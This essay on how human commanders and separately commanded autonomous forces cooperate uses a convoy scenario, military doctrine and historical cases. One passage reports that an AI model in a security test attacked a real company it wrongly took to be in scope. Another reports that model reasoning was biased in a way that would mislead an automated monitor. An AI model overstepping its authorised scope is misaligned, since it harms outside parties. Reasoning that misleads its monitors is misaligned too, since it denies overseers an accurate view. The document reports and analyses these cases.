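# How autonomous military forces and human commanders work together when each answers to a separate authority

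## What it means for machines and commanders to answer to separate authorities

Armed forces ordinarily put everyone working towards one military goal under one commander. This principle is called unity of command, and most of the vocabulary of military organisation is based on it. Two forces answer to separate authorities when neither commander has the right to give orders to the other's force, even if the forces share a goal, a stretch of sea and an enemy. Alliances have often had to work this way. Now one of the two forces may consist largely of autonomous systems, which are uncrewed boats, aircraft or vehicles that choose their own actions within a mission and limits that people have set.

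In a hypothetical case, a convoy of merchant ships has to pass through a narrow strait within reach of an enemy. Commander H leads the crewed warships that escort it. Commander M, also a human officer, leads an autonomous force of 40 boats and 160 aircraft. Both protect the convoy, but neither may give the other orders. If H sees a gap on the convoy's left side and one of M's boats idling half a mile away, H cannot send the boat there and can only ask M, who may refuse.

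The strait case preserves unity of command in part. Joint Staff J7's *JTF C2 and Organization* (2017), a US military guide to organising joint task forces, which combine units from several services, uses the principle in a broad and a narrow sense. In the broad sense, a single commander directs every force employed for a common purpose, and the convoy's defence has no such commander. In the narrow sense, two commanders may not hold the same kind of authority over the same force at the same time. H and M comply with this rule, since every boat and every frigate has one commander, but nobody on the scene can move a frigate and a boat with one order. The guide's substitute is unity of effort, in which forces cooperate towards an objective that both sides recognise, even if they belong to different command structures. This is weaker than unity of command because it lasts only as long as both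 sides agree on the objective.

### Command and control

When forces answer to separate authorities, it is useful to distinguish command from control, because a commander can hand over control and keep command. Military people usually use the two terms together, and not everyone sees a use in separating them. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) point out in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* that the historian Martin van Creveld used "command" for everything involved in running a force, much as people use "management" for running a company.

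The U.S. Air Force's *Command and Control* (2025) defines command as the authority and responsibility to lead an organisation to accomplish a mission, and control as the authority to employ forces to achieve it. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) defines control as authority over only part of the activities of subordinate organisations, or of organisations not normally under the commander. Command is broader and more personal. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Australian forces' description of a commander as someone who has responsibility, authority and accountability, makes decisions and leads. Software could make some of those decisions, but it is much harder to see what accountability would mean for an autonomous boat, since nobody can court-martial it.

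Engineers and many officers also use "control" to mean steering something. U.S. Air Force doctrine rejects that usage and treats control as an authority that one commander gives another. When the crew of a radar aircraft direct other aircraft in flight, the doctrine calls their work battle management. By the same definition, a technician who guides one of M's uncrewed boats into harbour with a joystick has no control over it, while M has control of all 40 boats even when nobody is steering them.

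Joey Gagnard, a columnist on defence technology, argues in The Cipher Brief's *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology* that autonomy lets a commander delegate control to a machine while keeping command and all responsibility for the mission. Under the Air Force definition, however, only another commander can receive delegated control. Much of this disagreement is probably about wording, since Gagnard seems to mean the moment-to-moment direction of a vehicle, which software can certainly take over. Gagnard and the Air Force both leave responsibility with the commander who delegates, so if one of M's aircraft fires on a fishing boat, M has to answer for it.

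Saying that machines "answer to" a separate authority is shorthand. M answers to M's own superiors for what the machines do, and the machines themselves are accountable to nobody. If H objects to something a boat does, H's dispute is with M.

### Four relationships between commanders

US joint doctrine contains a small set of standard relationships between commanders, which the Air Force publication restates. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's official web page, *Joint Doctrine Home*, joint doctrine is official advice, and the commander's judgement is paramount. The Air Force also allows commanders to grant authorities that fit none of the standard labels. The labels are easiest to understand if we suppose that someone senior to both officers gave H each kind of authority in turn.

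Operational control is the authority to organise and employ commands and forces, assign them tasks, designate objectives and give the direction necessary to accomplish the mission. With it, H could pair a squadron of M's boats with a frigate, send them to search the eastern entrance of the strait for mines, and give the squadron a different task the next day. H could not rewrite the squadron's training programme or discipline its technicians, because operational control excludes logistics, administration, discipline, internal organisation and unit training. The definition doesn't mention software. New software changes how the boats behave, much as training changes how a crew behaves, so by analogy H would have no right to install it. But this is an inference, and an officer could argue that changing a setting is a form of direction, which operational control includes.

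Operational control gives a commander less authority in NATO. The commander may use a force only within the strategic plan that the alliance's governing council has approved. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the commander must also keep the structure of the contributed force intact, so H could not detach that squadron. NATO commanders cannot pass on more authority than they received. Two officers from different traditions could therefore sign the same sentence and end up with different powers, which is a good reason to list the powers in writing.

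Tactical control covers only the detailed direction of movements or manoeuvres, within the operational area, that an assigned mission or task requires. Operational control includes it. With tactical control alone, H could tell eight of M's aircraft to fly two miles ahead of the leading ship and circle there until the convoy clears the narrows, but could not reorganise them or give them a different mission. In the U.S. Air Force account, tactical control is also enough to direct the use of force within the assigned task, so a loosely worded grant might give H a say over when the aircraft shoot. If the aircraft are armed, the order should state separately who has engagement authority, the right to approve an attack on a target.

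In a support relationship, each force keeps its own commander, and a superior over both directs one force to aid, protect, complement or sustain the other. US doctrine uses this relationship where neither operational nor tactical control would be appropriate. If the superior orders M to watch the convoy's flanks for H, H states what needs watching and when. M chooses which aircraft to send and how they search, within the latitude the superior allows. NATO requires the superior to specify the support's purpose, desired effect and scope, meaning the area, the available means and the period. If H wants sixty aircraft, M offers thirty and they cannot agree, the superior decides. Two forces whose chains of command never meet have no such superior, so they cannot have a support relationship in the doctrinal sense, even if they are willing to help each other.

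Coordinating authority is weaker still. Its holder can require other forces to consult but cannot compel them to agree. H could insist that M's staff discuss tomorrow's flight routes before any aircraft takes off. M could then leave the routes unchanged, and H's only recourse would be to refer the matter to whoever granted the authority.

Operational control would end the separation between H and M, and tactical control would suspend it for the length of a task. Support and coordinating authority preserve it, so they matter most for a force whose owner will not hand it over.

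### What "autonomous" means

Autonomy is how much a system does without a person's intervention, and it is separate from who commands the system. An aircraft flown remotely by a human pilot may belong to a foreign ally, and a highly autonomous boat may be under H's own command.

The most commonly cited test of autonomy in weapons is whether a system "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", which Hepworth and colleagues quote from a 2023 US Defense Department directive. They add that no definition or benchmark for a fully autonomous weapon is universally accepted. The literature they review generally treats autonomy as a spectrum, in which a system may direct its own movement and, to varying degrees, its own sensing, identifying and engaging.

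These functions can be separated because they can use different software and require different permissions. On one of M's boats, a navigation program reads the radar and the charts, works out a course around a tanker and moves the rudder. Another program compares camera images with known types of vessel and reports a probable attack craft. Firing the boat's gun is a further step, and the designers can make it depend on a signal from a person. If they do, the boat is autonomous in navigation but not in attack. There is good reason to require that signal, because nobody can recall a shot, whereas the boat can correct a wrong turn and usually loses only time.

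Simonetti and Tripodi divided tasks between machines and people in a similar way. In 2020, they expected automation to speed up observing, orienting and acting, while deciding would still need a human "on the loop", a supervisor who applies judgement and experience. But they recognised that the quest for faster military options may take people out of many of these steps.

What an autonomous system is permitted to do can change after it leaves the factory. In The Cipher Brief, Gagnard contrasts an order to find the enemy within a defined area with an order to identify and destroy targets there, and places the second, more permissive order in a high-intensity conflict with no civilians present. The same aircraft might have permission only to search on Monday and permission to destroy what it finds on Tuesday. A definition based on what a system *can* do leaves out what it is permitted to do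 on a given day.

The aircraft looks identical from the bridge of a frigate on both days. H could radio the captain of a crewed ship and ask what it was going to do. An uncrewed aircraft has no captain aboard, and its next action depends on limits that M set, perhaps hours earlier, and on how the software applies them to what its sensors detect. Experience in human coalitions starts to be less useful here, because it has accustomed commanders to working beside allies they cannot order, but less so to working beside an aircraft with no one aboard to explain its actions.

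### Where separate authority comes from

Separate authority can arise in at least four ways. One is that a state may create a separate command for its autonomous systems, as with the Autonomous Warfare Command and the robotic systems commander that the US Navy has proposed. The human commanders and the machines would then serve the same government but report to it through different officers.

Countries that lend forces to a coalition keep some authority over them. NATO members, for example, transfer authority under conditions of function, time and location, but keep full command of their personnel throughout. They may also add national caveats, which are limits on what their forces may do.

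A supplier that can change the software has no military authority, but one of its updates could alter how all 160 of M's aircraft behave without any order from M, and its refusal to supply one could ground them.

Finally, a state may divide power over its forces so that no single officer could use all of them to seize the government.

These origins determine how far up one has to go to find somebody who can overrule both sides. For two commands of the same state, it may be a theatre commander, or at worst the head of government. A coalition may also have a common commander, but that officer can decide only within the authority the countries have transferred. With a supplier, there is a contract and perhaps a court, but neither can settle a dispute fast enough to help a convoy under attack. Where a state has split the power deliberately, an officer who could easily overrule both halves would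 defeat the purpose. The strait case does not specify the origin, but in all four the boat is half a mile from the gap and H may not send it.

The designer of an arrangement for H and M has to work in order, because later steps depend on earlier ones. The designer starts with how orders travel inside each force, then chooses the relationship between the two commanders and writes down who may order, refuse and stop what. The two staffs can then keep their forces out of each other's way, agree what information to exchange and work out how one side asks the other to do a task. Rules for conflicting orders come next, followed by plans for lost contact and limits on what any one commander or supplier can control. The last step is to test the whole arrangement.

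## How orders travel in an autonomous force and in a human one

H and M both need to know what is waiting at the eastern entrance of the strait. H orders a frigate to search the area and report, and M gives the same order to ten of the uncrewed boats. H has learned over a career what happens to such an order between the flagship and the frigate, but much less of that experience applies to the boats.

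### One order, two chains

The frigate's captain must first be sure the order is genuine. It arrives over an encrypted link in a familiar format, perhaps in the voice of an officer the captain knows, and the captain can call back if anything seems odd. M's boats check a digital signature, a number that the sender's computer calculates from the message and a secret key. The signature is very hard to forge without the key, but it shows only that somebody used M's key. If a thief or an overconfident deputy uses it to send an order, the signature is just as valid, and the boats have no way to recognize that the order is out of character for M.

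The captain also knows that H wants the search because of worries about mines and fast attack craft, so the captain will ignore the fishing fleet that works there every morning. If the fleet is missing, the captain will probably report that too, since the fishermen may have had a reason to stay home. On M's side, planning software turns the order into a file with the corners of the area, the search pattern, the kinds of object to look for and the level of confidence at which a boat should report one. The file doesn't list an absent fishing fleet, so the boats don't report it to M.

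More capable software can take an order in ordinary language and infer some of its purpose, but the inference can be wrong. In its September 2026 assessment of security tests that had gone wrong, Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, described a model that correctly recognised its target as a real company. The model assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional target and could be reached from the test network, and attacked it. The instructions had not stated which systems were in scope. The model went ahead much less often when it had clues that nobody had authorised the attack, which suggests that M should state the limits of the search area in the order, even where any sailor would find them obvious.

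Next, the captain divides the work among the navigator, the sonar operators and the helicopter crew. H's staff have already fitted the search to the fuel, the weather and the movements of other ships. *The Machine Staff*, published in War on the Rocks, explains that staffs exist because no commander can absorb all the information such planning needs. AI can now do part of this work. In a trial at a US air base, an AI system produced plans in under a minute, and 97 per cent of them were viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable. However, the supplier had cleaned up the data beforehand, and the trial lasted only two weeks. *The Machine Staff* proposes using AI to shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information, while largely keeping the people who coordinate it and answer for it.

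There may be no person between M and the boats. M can send its message to all ten at once, or to a program that divides the area into ten strips and assigns one to each boat. Hepworth and colleagues expect that machines could split a mission this way and delegate the parts to other machines.

If an order is unclear, the captain asks, for example, whether the area includes the anchorage where neutral tankers are lying. Hepworth and colleagues imagine how a machine might do the same, in a fictional episode about an uncrewed ground vehicle that has to carry a wounded soldier to surgery. The commander gives the order aloud, chooses one of three routes that the vehicle offers, and hears the mission read back. If leaving the route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. Dust slows the vehicle, which adds 2 to 3 per cent, so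 it carries on and sends a short message. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves when the news arrives.

Hepworth and colleagues regard this as the initiative a good human subordinate would show. It probably is, and the wounded soldier benefits. But a limit that lapses when the radio fails is of little use to a neighbouring force. If M has told H that the boats will stay east of a certain line, H needs to know whether the limit still holds when M cannot reach the boats.

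The captain may also refuse an order, for instance because the chart shows a minefield, but will have to justify the refusal afterwards. An autonomous boat declines an order only when the order fails one of the software's checks, such as whether its signature is valid or the search area is within permitted waters. If the search ends in a collision, an inquiry can ask the captain why the frigate turned when it did. Accountability is harder to assign when vehicles steer themselves. Nissen and Place (2014), in *Toward Computational Modeling of C2 for Teams of Autonomous Systems and People*, found it unclear whether the commander, the operator, the engineer or the manufacturer should answer for an aircraft flying autonomously. U.S. Air Force doctrine holds the commander responsible, who may understand the boat's behaviour less well than the engineer does.

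### What makes up a machine's command line

M's order works only because several things are already in place aboard the boats, and different people may have put them there.

Access credentials are the keys and passwords that determine whose messages the boats accept. Whoever issues them can add a second commander or lock M out. The mission file holds the details of the search. An officer on M's staff who moves one corner of the search area by a mile changes the order, even though it goes out under M's signature. Coded limits are rules the mission file cannot override, such as a line the boats may not cross or a ban on firing without a signal from a person. An engineer ashore who draws such a line has a veto over any order from M to cross it.

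The trained model is the software that recognises objects. Its developers adjusted it on many labelled images until its answers were good enough, instead of writing down what an attack craft looks like. If those images included few of the narrow wooden boats that local fishermen use, the model may classify fishing boats as attack craft, and M could read every order and mission file without finding the mistake.

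Finally, the update channel is the link that carries new software to the boats. Since an update can alter any of the other parts, this channel usually gives its controller the most power. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes US guidance, in force since September 2026, that requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. This review helps with the quality of a change, but a sound update could still arrive halfway through M's search, so M also needs a say over the timing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to make sure that no supplier can disable a system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

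None of these people has command authority over M's force, because nobody has recognised their right to give it orders, but in practice they have some control over it. Similarly, the people who train the frigate's crew and write its manuals shape how it searches, but no training school can retrain a crew overnight while the ship is at sea. H will notice the difference when asking M for a favour, such as having the boats search two miles further west. If a coded limit prevents this, M may be willing but unable to help, and somebody has to find out who set the limit.

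### Commanding machines by intent

In mission command, a superior states the purpose, the limits and the desired result, and leaves the method to the subordinate. Hepworth and colleagues want to extend this to machines under the name "meaningful human command", replacing "meaningful human control", in which a person supervises a system closely enough to step in. Close supervision needs a steady radio link, which an enemy can jam, and it slows down machines bought for their speed. The phrase "meaningful human command" comes from a 2023 paper by S. K. Devitt, who meant it to work through instructions settled beforehand, called advance control directives.

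Their argument depends on how far the principles of mission command apply to a machine. R. J. Bunker assessed this in 2020 for the Association of the United States Army, and Hepworth and colleagues revised the assessment.

| Principle | Applies to machines? Bunker, 2020 | Applies to machines? Hepworth and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | In some contexts | Yes, in a functional sense |
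| Commander's intent | In some contexts | Yes |
| Mission orders | In some contexts | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | In some contexts | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

Mutual trust stays at "no" because M can come to have confidence in a boat, but the boat doesn't trust M. Disciplined initiative means acting independently towards the commander's aim while staying within the commander's intent, as the vehicle more or less did at the fallen tree.

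Four of the six answers have moved towards "yes" on thin evidence, largely the evacuation story, in which the vehicle succeeds because its authors wrote it that way. They also acknowledge that research on shared understanding has so far measured only the human side, and that nobody has defined what understanding would be in a machine, which is hard to reconcile with the "yes" in the second row. The "yes" for risk acceptance also seems too generous. Software can calculate the chance of losing a boat, but accepting a risk also means being ready to bear the loss, and the loss would fall on M and any of H's sailors nearby.

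In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Cody Nichols (2026), a former enlisted airman who became an officer and led cyber missions, describes running dozens of AI agents on graphics cards and small computers in a basement at home in Maryland. The agents look for underpriced AI hardware and keep working within their owner's intent when the owner is out of reach. Nichols thinks the US military should stop treating agents as tools and organise them as subordinates under human commanders. Unlike a person who takes up a post, an agent does not become answerable for what it does, so the commander has to take responsibility for every authority and every risk.

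Nichols wants commanders to qualify agents on the mission's actual tasks, much as they certify a crew, because general scores can mislead. One recent model solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Under this approach, M would test the boats on searching a crowded strait rather than infer that skill from their performance elsewhere. Nichols also wants units to control their own models, since agents that run on a company's servers answer to the company as well as to the unit.

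Hepworth and colleagues spread accountability across a unit's controls and norms, whereas Nichols puts it all on one person. Nichols's version is more useful when two forces answer to separate authorities, because H needs one officer to go to when a boat does something alarming. But it is fair to that officer only if M really controls the credentials, limits, model and updates, and few commanders will. The evidence from the basement is also modest, because a bad decision there wastes some money, while one in the strait could sink a ferry.

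Nichols cites the White House memorandum in support of the word "subordinate". The memorandum orders an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons so that AI systems "respect the chain of command", and Nichols argues that respect requires the ability to break a rule, which no mere tool has. This reads a lot into one verb, since the memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals and calls for steerable and controllable systems, which an engineer could supply without giving the boats any discretion.

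A new headquarters would give the machines a senior human commander but still leave open whether that officer should regard them as subordinates or as equipment. Nichols mentions a Senate bill that would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the defence secretary has since ordered preparations for such a command by October 2027, while the Senate's provision could still be dropped from the final law.

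### Whether a machine should refuse an unlawful order

Under customary international law, every combatant must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, roughly one that a person of ordinary understanding would recognise as a crime, such as an order to torture a prisoner. In 2021, Grimal and Pollard, two scholars of international law, argued in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* that machines should also refuse such orders, and could do so better than soldiers.

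One argument starts from the duty of attackers to take feasible precautions to spare civilians. Once a force has AI that checks targets better than people can, using it becomes a feasible precaution, and a commander who is obliged to use it should also respect its refusals. A soldier who doubts an order may keep quiet for fear of a court martial or of looking like a coward, but a machine isn't under that pressure.

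Grimal and Pollard show that national rules on disobedience differ. American soldiers must refuse orders that they know, or should know, to be unlawful. Their German counterparts may also refuse an order that violates human dignity or serves no military purpose. When an American lieutenant refused to deploy to Iraq in 2006 because he thought the war illegal, the courts would not accept the argument, and he left the army with a less than honourable discharge. A German major refused to work on a software project that might have supported the same war, and in 2005 a court acquitted him on grounds of conscience. Software written in the two countries would probably differ in the same way.

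The test that Grimal and Pollard propose for machines leaves out human dignity, which they consider impossible to quantify, and has four stages:

1. The system checks that the order is authentic.
2. It checks that the target is military, that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the military advantage, and that the attacker has taken all practicable precautions.
3. It compares the order with the customs of war, the applicable treaties and the national military manuals.
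4. It lets the order proceed, while the checks keep running, or it refuses.

The system can refuse an order in three ways. It may tell the person who gave the order what is wrong and allow a similar one, reject the order outright but allow similar ones later, or reject it and block similar ones in future. M's order to search and report would pass easily. If M added "and sink any attack craft you find", the software would have to repeat the second stage for every vessel it met.

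Grimal and Pollard go further than the law and would have the machine reject even a lawful order if it showed signs of human error or of a motive such as revenge. It is hard to see how a boat could detect revenge in an order a dozen words long, and a commander furious with the enemy may still have picked the right target.

The more modest version also faces objections. The paper cites the legal scholar Tetyana Krupiy, who argues that disobeying an unlawful order takes agency and nuanced reasoning. It replies, in effect, that the law's main tests can be turned into calculations because people and objects can be given numerical values, a claim it admits is controversial. The claim matters because the second stage has to weigh lives against military advantage, and a machine with the wrong values would regularly refuse good orders and pass bad ones.

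Their favourite comparison is with an aircraft's anti-stall system, which corrects the pilot's error, but they concede in a footnote that a malfunction in such a system led to the grounding of every Boeing 737 Max in 2019. A mistaken refusal in the strait might leave the convoy undefended. An enemy who worked out what triggers refusals could also surround its attack craft with fishing boats. That may stop a human commander too, but it could stop all 200 of M's vehicles at the same moment and for the same reason.

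The most serious difficulty is that whoever writes a machine's rules decides what it will refuse to do. Grimal and Pollard note that a state could use the same technology to make its forces follow orders closely. Soldiers may each have their own conscience, but identical boats all follow the same rules, so one update could remove the refusals from the entire force. That would suit a leader who wanted its loyalty. Companies can also write refusals, and Nichols gives that as a reason for not yet running a newer model.

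A machine that stops and asks is therefore easier to justify than one that overrules its commander. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the existing US directive requires designs to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A system that blocks all similar orders in future would fit badly with that requirement. Automatic refusals are easiest to defend when M can state them in advance, which also lets H plan around them. For example, M could state that no boat will fire on a hospital ship or act on an order that lacks a valid signature.

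### Scale, shared errors and punishment

Suppose H gets one digit wrong in the coordinates of the search. Four people handle the order before the frigate turns, and each has an even chance of noticing the mistake. If they check independently, all four will miss it only one time in 16. Now suppose M makes the same mistake, and one staff officer looks at the order before it goes out. The officer will miss it one time in two, and within seconds every boat and aircraft on the list may be heading for the wrong place. An army with thousands of such vehicles could misdirect them all just as quickly. Software can catch mistakes its designers foresaw, such as a search area on dry land, but is less likely to catch a plausible but wrong location at sea.

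Identical units can also share a single error. Suppose each of M's 160 aircraft has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking a certain fishing boat for an attack craft. If the errors were independent, one or two aircraft would get it wrong and the rest would outvote them. If the error lies in the model they all use, there is a 1 per cent chance that all 160 make it and a 99 per cent chance that none does. The average number of errors is 1.6 in both cases, but a vote can't correct an error that every aircraft makes. Real aircraft would fall somewhere in between, because they see the boat from different angles. In the tests Anthropic assessed, four separate runs of one model attacked the same real company.

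Separate command does not protect H from this. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, published in War on the Rocks, a test pilot explains that the US Air Force's new uncrewed combat aircraft all share one core of autonomy software, which in theory could also run on aircraft owned by other services or allies. If H's ships carry drones with the same core as M's, the two forces share a blind spot. Human checkers may share it too. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) uses the term "algorithmic monoculture" for the loss of varied thinking that lets people notice what a shared model misses.

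Shared errors are hard to spot because good autonomous behaviour can look strange. The test pilot's instinct was to stop when an aircraft did something surprising, but a surprising action by these systems may be correct, so the pilot advises operators to judge each one on its merits. M can check the boats' data, but when H sees ten of them turn north together, H cannot tell whether they have found something or have all made the same mistake.

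An autonomous force has no equivalent of punishment. A British sailor who disobeys a lawful command can go to prison for up to ten years, and one who obeys a manifestly unlawful order may face a war crimes trial, so a sailor has reason to think carefully before either obeying or disobeying. Engineers can correct a boat's software, which may prevent the next accident more reliably than prison would, but the family of a fisherman killed in an accident would still have nobody to hold to account. If M takes the blame for every flaw, including those that no commander could have found, M will be reluctant to use the force at all. It would be more sensible to hold M responsible for the orders and the testing, and the people behind the model and the updates responsible for their own work.

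Machines also have advantages. Nissen and Place considered them better than people in consistency, memory and endurance, but worse in adaptability and judgement under uncertainty. A lookout on the frigate will miss things after a long night, while the boat's camera works as well at dawn as it did at dusk. A boat always obeys a coded speed limit, even when a warship's crew would be tempted to hurry. One correction can reach all 40 boats in an afternoon, while retraining 40 crews could take months.

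The boats can also keep far better records than a crew. A log can hold every order with its signature and time, the software version, what the sensors detected and what the boat did next, so an inquiry need not depend on what frightened people remember. If a boat sinks, its log is lost unless the boat has already transmitted it. An agent's written account of its own reasons is less reliable than these records. Anthropic at first accepted its models' statements that they believed they were in a simulation, but later concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief. In one incident, the model's written reasoning would have led an automated monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. If a boat rams a ferry, investigators should therefore start with the radar record and the rudder commands.

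## Choosing how closely to join the two commands

When ten of M's boats turn north for no visible reason, H will probably first want to command them. The organisers of the convoy's defence could choose from six arrangements, the tightest of which puts one officer in charge of everything. The other five leave M more freedom, and most are quicker to set up, which matters if the convoy sails on Thursday.

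### From separate areas to a single commander

The loosest arrangement gives each commander a part of the sea. M defends everything to the left of the convoy, H defends everything to the right, and neither crosses the line without asking. This doesn't address who has authority, so planners can combine it with any of the other arrangements. It needs little more than a line that both forces can find on a chart, and it keeps working when the radios fail. The drawback is that the force on one side of the line doesn't help defend the other. Suppose M's 40 boats can stop 20 attack craft at once and H's warships can stop 10. If 15 craft attack on H's side, five get through, although the two forces could have stopped 30 between them. An enemy who works out where the line runs can choose which force to fight. Separate areas suit forces that would endanger each other if they mixed, or that have hardly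 worked together.

Under voluntary cooperation, H and M help each other when they see fit. This takes goodwill and a radio channel but no signed agreement, so allies often start this way. But neither commander has to help the other, and a job may go undone because each assumes the other is doing it. Asking also takes time. If H waits three minutes for M to agree to a request, an attack craft approaching at 40 knots gets two nautical miles closer. Voluntary cooperation works well enough for favours that can wait, such as lending an aircraft to look for a missing lifeboat drill marker, but poorly for anything the convoy's survival depends on.

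Coordinating authority, which someone has to grant, obliges M's staff to consult but not to agree. It usually works through liaison officers, whom each commander sends to the other's headquarters. M's liaison officer on the flagship has to know the boats' coded limits and be able to reach M's staff at any hour, so M has to give up a good officer. The arrangement is most useful the evening before the passage, when there is time to argue about routes, and loses most of its value once the shooting starts.

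A support relationship obliges M to help but lets M decide how. It needs a common superior who will set the terms and be available to settle disagreements between the two officers. H gives up any claim to particular boats, and M may have to leave other work undone. This relationship suits cases where one force clearly has the main job and the other force's commander understands that force's equipment best.

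If H needs a few boats to turn whenever a frigate turns, even a support relationship may be too slow, and H may want tactical control of them for the passage. H's staff would then have to know how to direct the boats, and M couldn't use them for anything else during that time. The handover of a crewed vessel takes effect when the captain learns whose orders to follow, but M's boats also need a technician to add H's key to the list of senders they accept and remove it afterwards. If the technician forgets to remove the key, H's staff can still send the boats orders after their authority to do so has ended.

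A single commander can move any frigate or boat with one order, without asking anyone else. This arrangement is hard to set up, though. Both owners have to agree on the officer, one of them has to give up its say, and the new headquarters needs staff who understand both warships and autonomous boats. A mistake at that headquarters also affects both forces. The arrangement is worth the trouble in a long campaign, particularly if there are too few boats and ships and somebody has to decide which side of the convoy gets less protection.

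### Mutual cooperation in Hawaii

In 1941 the US Army and Navy defended Hawaii by "mutual cooperation", their official term for working together voluntarily as equals. Lieutenant General Walter Short commanded the Army's radars, fighters and anti-aircraft guns there and was responsible for protecting the fleet in harbour. Admiral Husband Kimmel commanded the Pacific Fleet, and the Navy was responsible for long-range search over the ocean. Only the president had authority over both men.

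The Army and Navy in Hawaii had sensible plans. In March 1941 their air commanders correctly predicted a surprise dawn attack by carrier aircraft. The services also agreed that the Navy would direct Army bombers sent against enemy ships, and that the Army would direct Navy fighters defending the island. But these arrangements would take effect only when both services agreed that an attack was imminent enough, and they had not agreed by the morning of 7 December.

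Both commanders received warnings from Washington on 27 November. Short prepared for sabotage and had the aircraft parked close together so that guards could watch them more easily. He assumed that the Navy was searching the ocean, but it was not searching to the north, where the Japanese carriers were. Kimmel assumed that the Army was on full alert. They met several times in the next ten days without either discovering his mistake. On the morning of the attack, a destroyer sank a submarine near the harbour entrance over an hour before the bombs fell, and an Army radar detected a large formation of aircraft nearly an hour before the attack. The Navy did not tell the Army about the submarine. The Army officer who took the radar report thought the aircraft were American and did not tell the Navy, which had no liaison officer on duty in the Army's information centre.

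In its 1946 report, the congressional committee that investigated the attack blamed mutual cooperation for these false assumptions and recommended a single commander at every military outpost. Washington had put one in charge of Hawaii within two weeks of the attack. The committee was right about the assumptions, because an officer in charge of both forces would have had to know whether anyone was searching to the north.

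A single commander might still have been unprepared. Hawaii had too few long-range aircraft to search in every direction every day. Short told Washington that the Army was on alert against sabotage, and nobody there replied that this was not enough. A single commander who expected sabotage might have parked the Navy's aircraft close together, as Short did the Army's. In the Philippines, the bombers, fighters and radar all belonged to the Army, yet Japanese aircraft destroyed about half of its heavy bombers there, mostly on the ground, some nine hours after the news from Hawaii had arrived.

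Unlike Kimmel's patrol aircraft, M's boats can automatically report their search areas every minute. H would not have to assume where they were searching, but H's staff would still need to read the reports and notice the unsearched patch of sea.

### Dividing the air war over North Vietnam

The US Air Force and Navy began bombing North Vietnam together in 1965, the Air Force mainly from Thailand and the Navy from carriers off the coast. At first they took turns in set time slots. By the spring of 1966 they had divided the country into six areas, called "route packages", and split the sixth in two. The Navy took four of the resulting seven areas, all on the coast. The Air Force took two, including the area around Hanoi, and the southernmost went to General William Westmoreland, who commanded US forces in South Vietnam. An admiral in Hawaii directed the whole campaign through separate Air Force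 and Navy headquarters.

The packages mostly kept the two services' aircraft out of each other's way, and pilots who flew over the same stretch of coast for months learned where the guns were. But when cloud covered one service's areas, its aircraft could not simply bomb in the other's. General William Momyer, who commanded the Air Force's side of the war from 1966 to 1968, argued in *Airpower in Three Wars* (1978) that exclusive areas gave up the ability to concentrate aircraft where they were most needed. Momyer was not neutral, since he had wanted the Navy's aircraft under Air Force direction, but the 15 attack craft illustrate the same problem.

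The bombing of 1965 to 1968 failed to stop supplies from moving south or to make North Vietnam give up the war. This was mainly because President Johnson's government put many important targets off limits, and because the fighting in the south required few supplies, which came largely from China and the Soviet Union. The route packages contributed little to the failure. In 1972 American aircraft bombed the North again with the packages still largely in place, but with fewer political limits and much better guided bombs, and did far more damage to bridges and railways. The packages therefore probably wasted some flights in both campaigns without deciding the result of either.

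One benefit of the packages would be smaller for M, because an autonomous aircraft can load the map of any area before take-off, whereas a pilot needed months to learn a stretch of coast. Mixing two forces that do not understand each other's movements is still dangerous, and may be more so when one of them has no pilots.

### A single manager in 1968

In South Vietnam, a Marine general commanded both the Marine infantry and the Marine aircraft that supported it. The infantry had relatively little artillery and relied on the aircraft to make up for it. Most of the Army got its air support from the Air Force. Having two systems caused few problems while the Marines had the northern provinces largely to themselves. Early in 1968, however, several Army units moved north and North Vietnamese troops besieged a Marine base at Khe Sanh, so aircraft from both systems were arriving over the same hills.

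Westmoreland commanded both the Marines and Momyer's airmen. On 8 March he made Momyer the "single manager" for air power, with authority to direct the Marines' strike and reconnaissance aircraft but not their helicopters. The Marines objected that a battalion now had to request a planned strike much further in advance, and that their infantry could no longer be sure of getting aircraft that had been bought for them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff could not agree, and in May the deputy defence secretary, Paul Nitze, upheld Westmoreland, who later wrote in a memoir that this was the only dispute of the war that made him consider resigning. After Nitze's ruling, Momyer's headquarters relaxed the system and gave out many of the planned flights in weekly blocks, which the Marines could use much as they liked.

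Khe Sanh held, but not because of the single-manager system. The system's first missions flew in the last third of March, when the siege was almost over, and the enormous bombardment around the base had taken place under the old arrangements. The new system clearly caused a dispute that reached the Pentagon. It also made requests for air support slower, and its designers had to fix the process within three months.

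Better planning software would weaken the Marines' complaint about delay, since a computer can redo a day's schedule in minutes. It would not address their other complaint, which also applies to M's force. Like the Marines' force, M's has parts that depend on each other, because the aircraft find things and the boats deal with them. If H took control of the aircraft to watch the convoy's right side, the boats on the left would lose most of what they see.

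### One air commander in 1991

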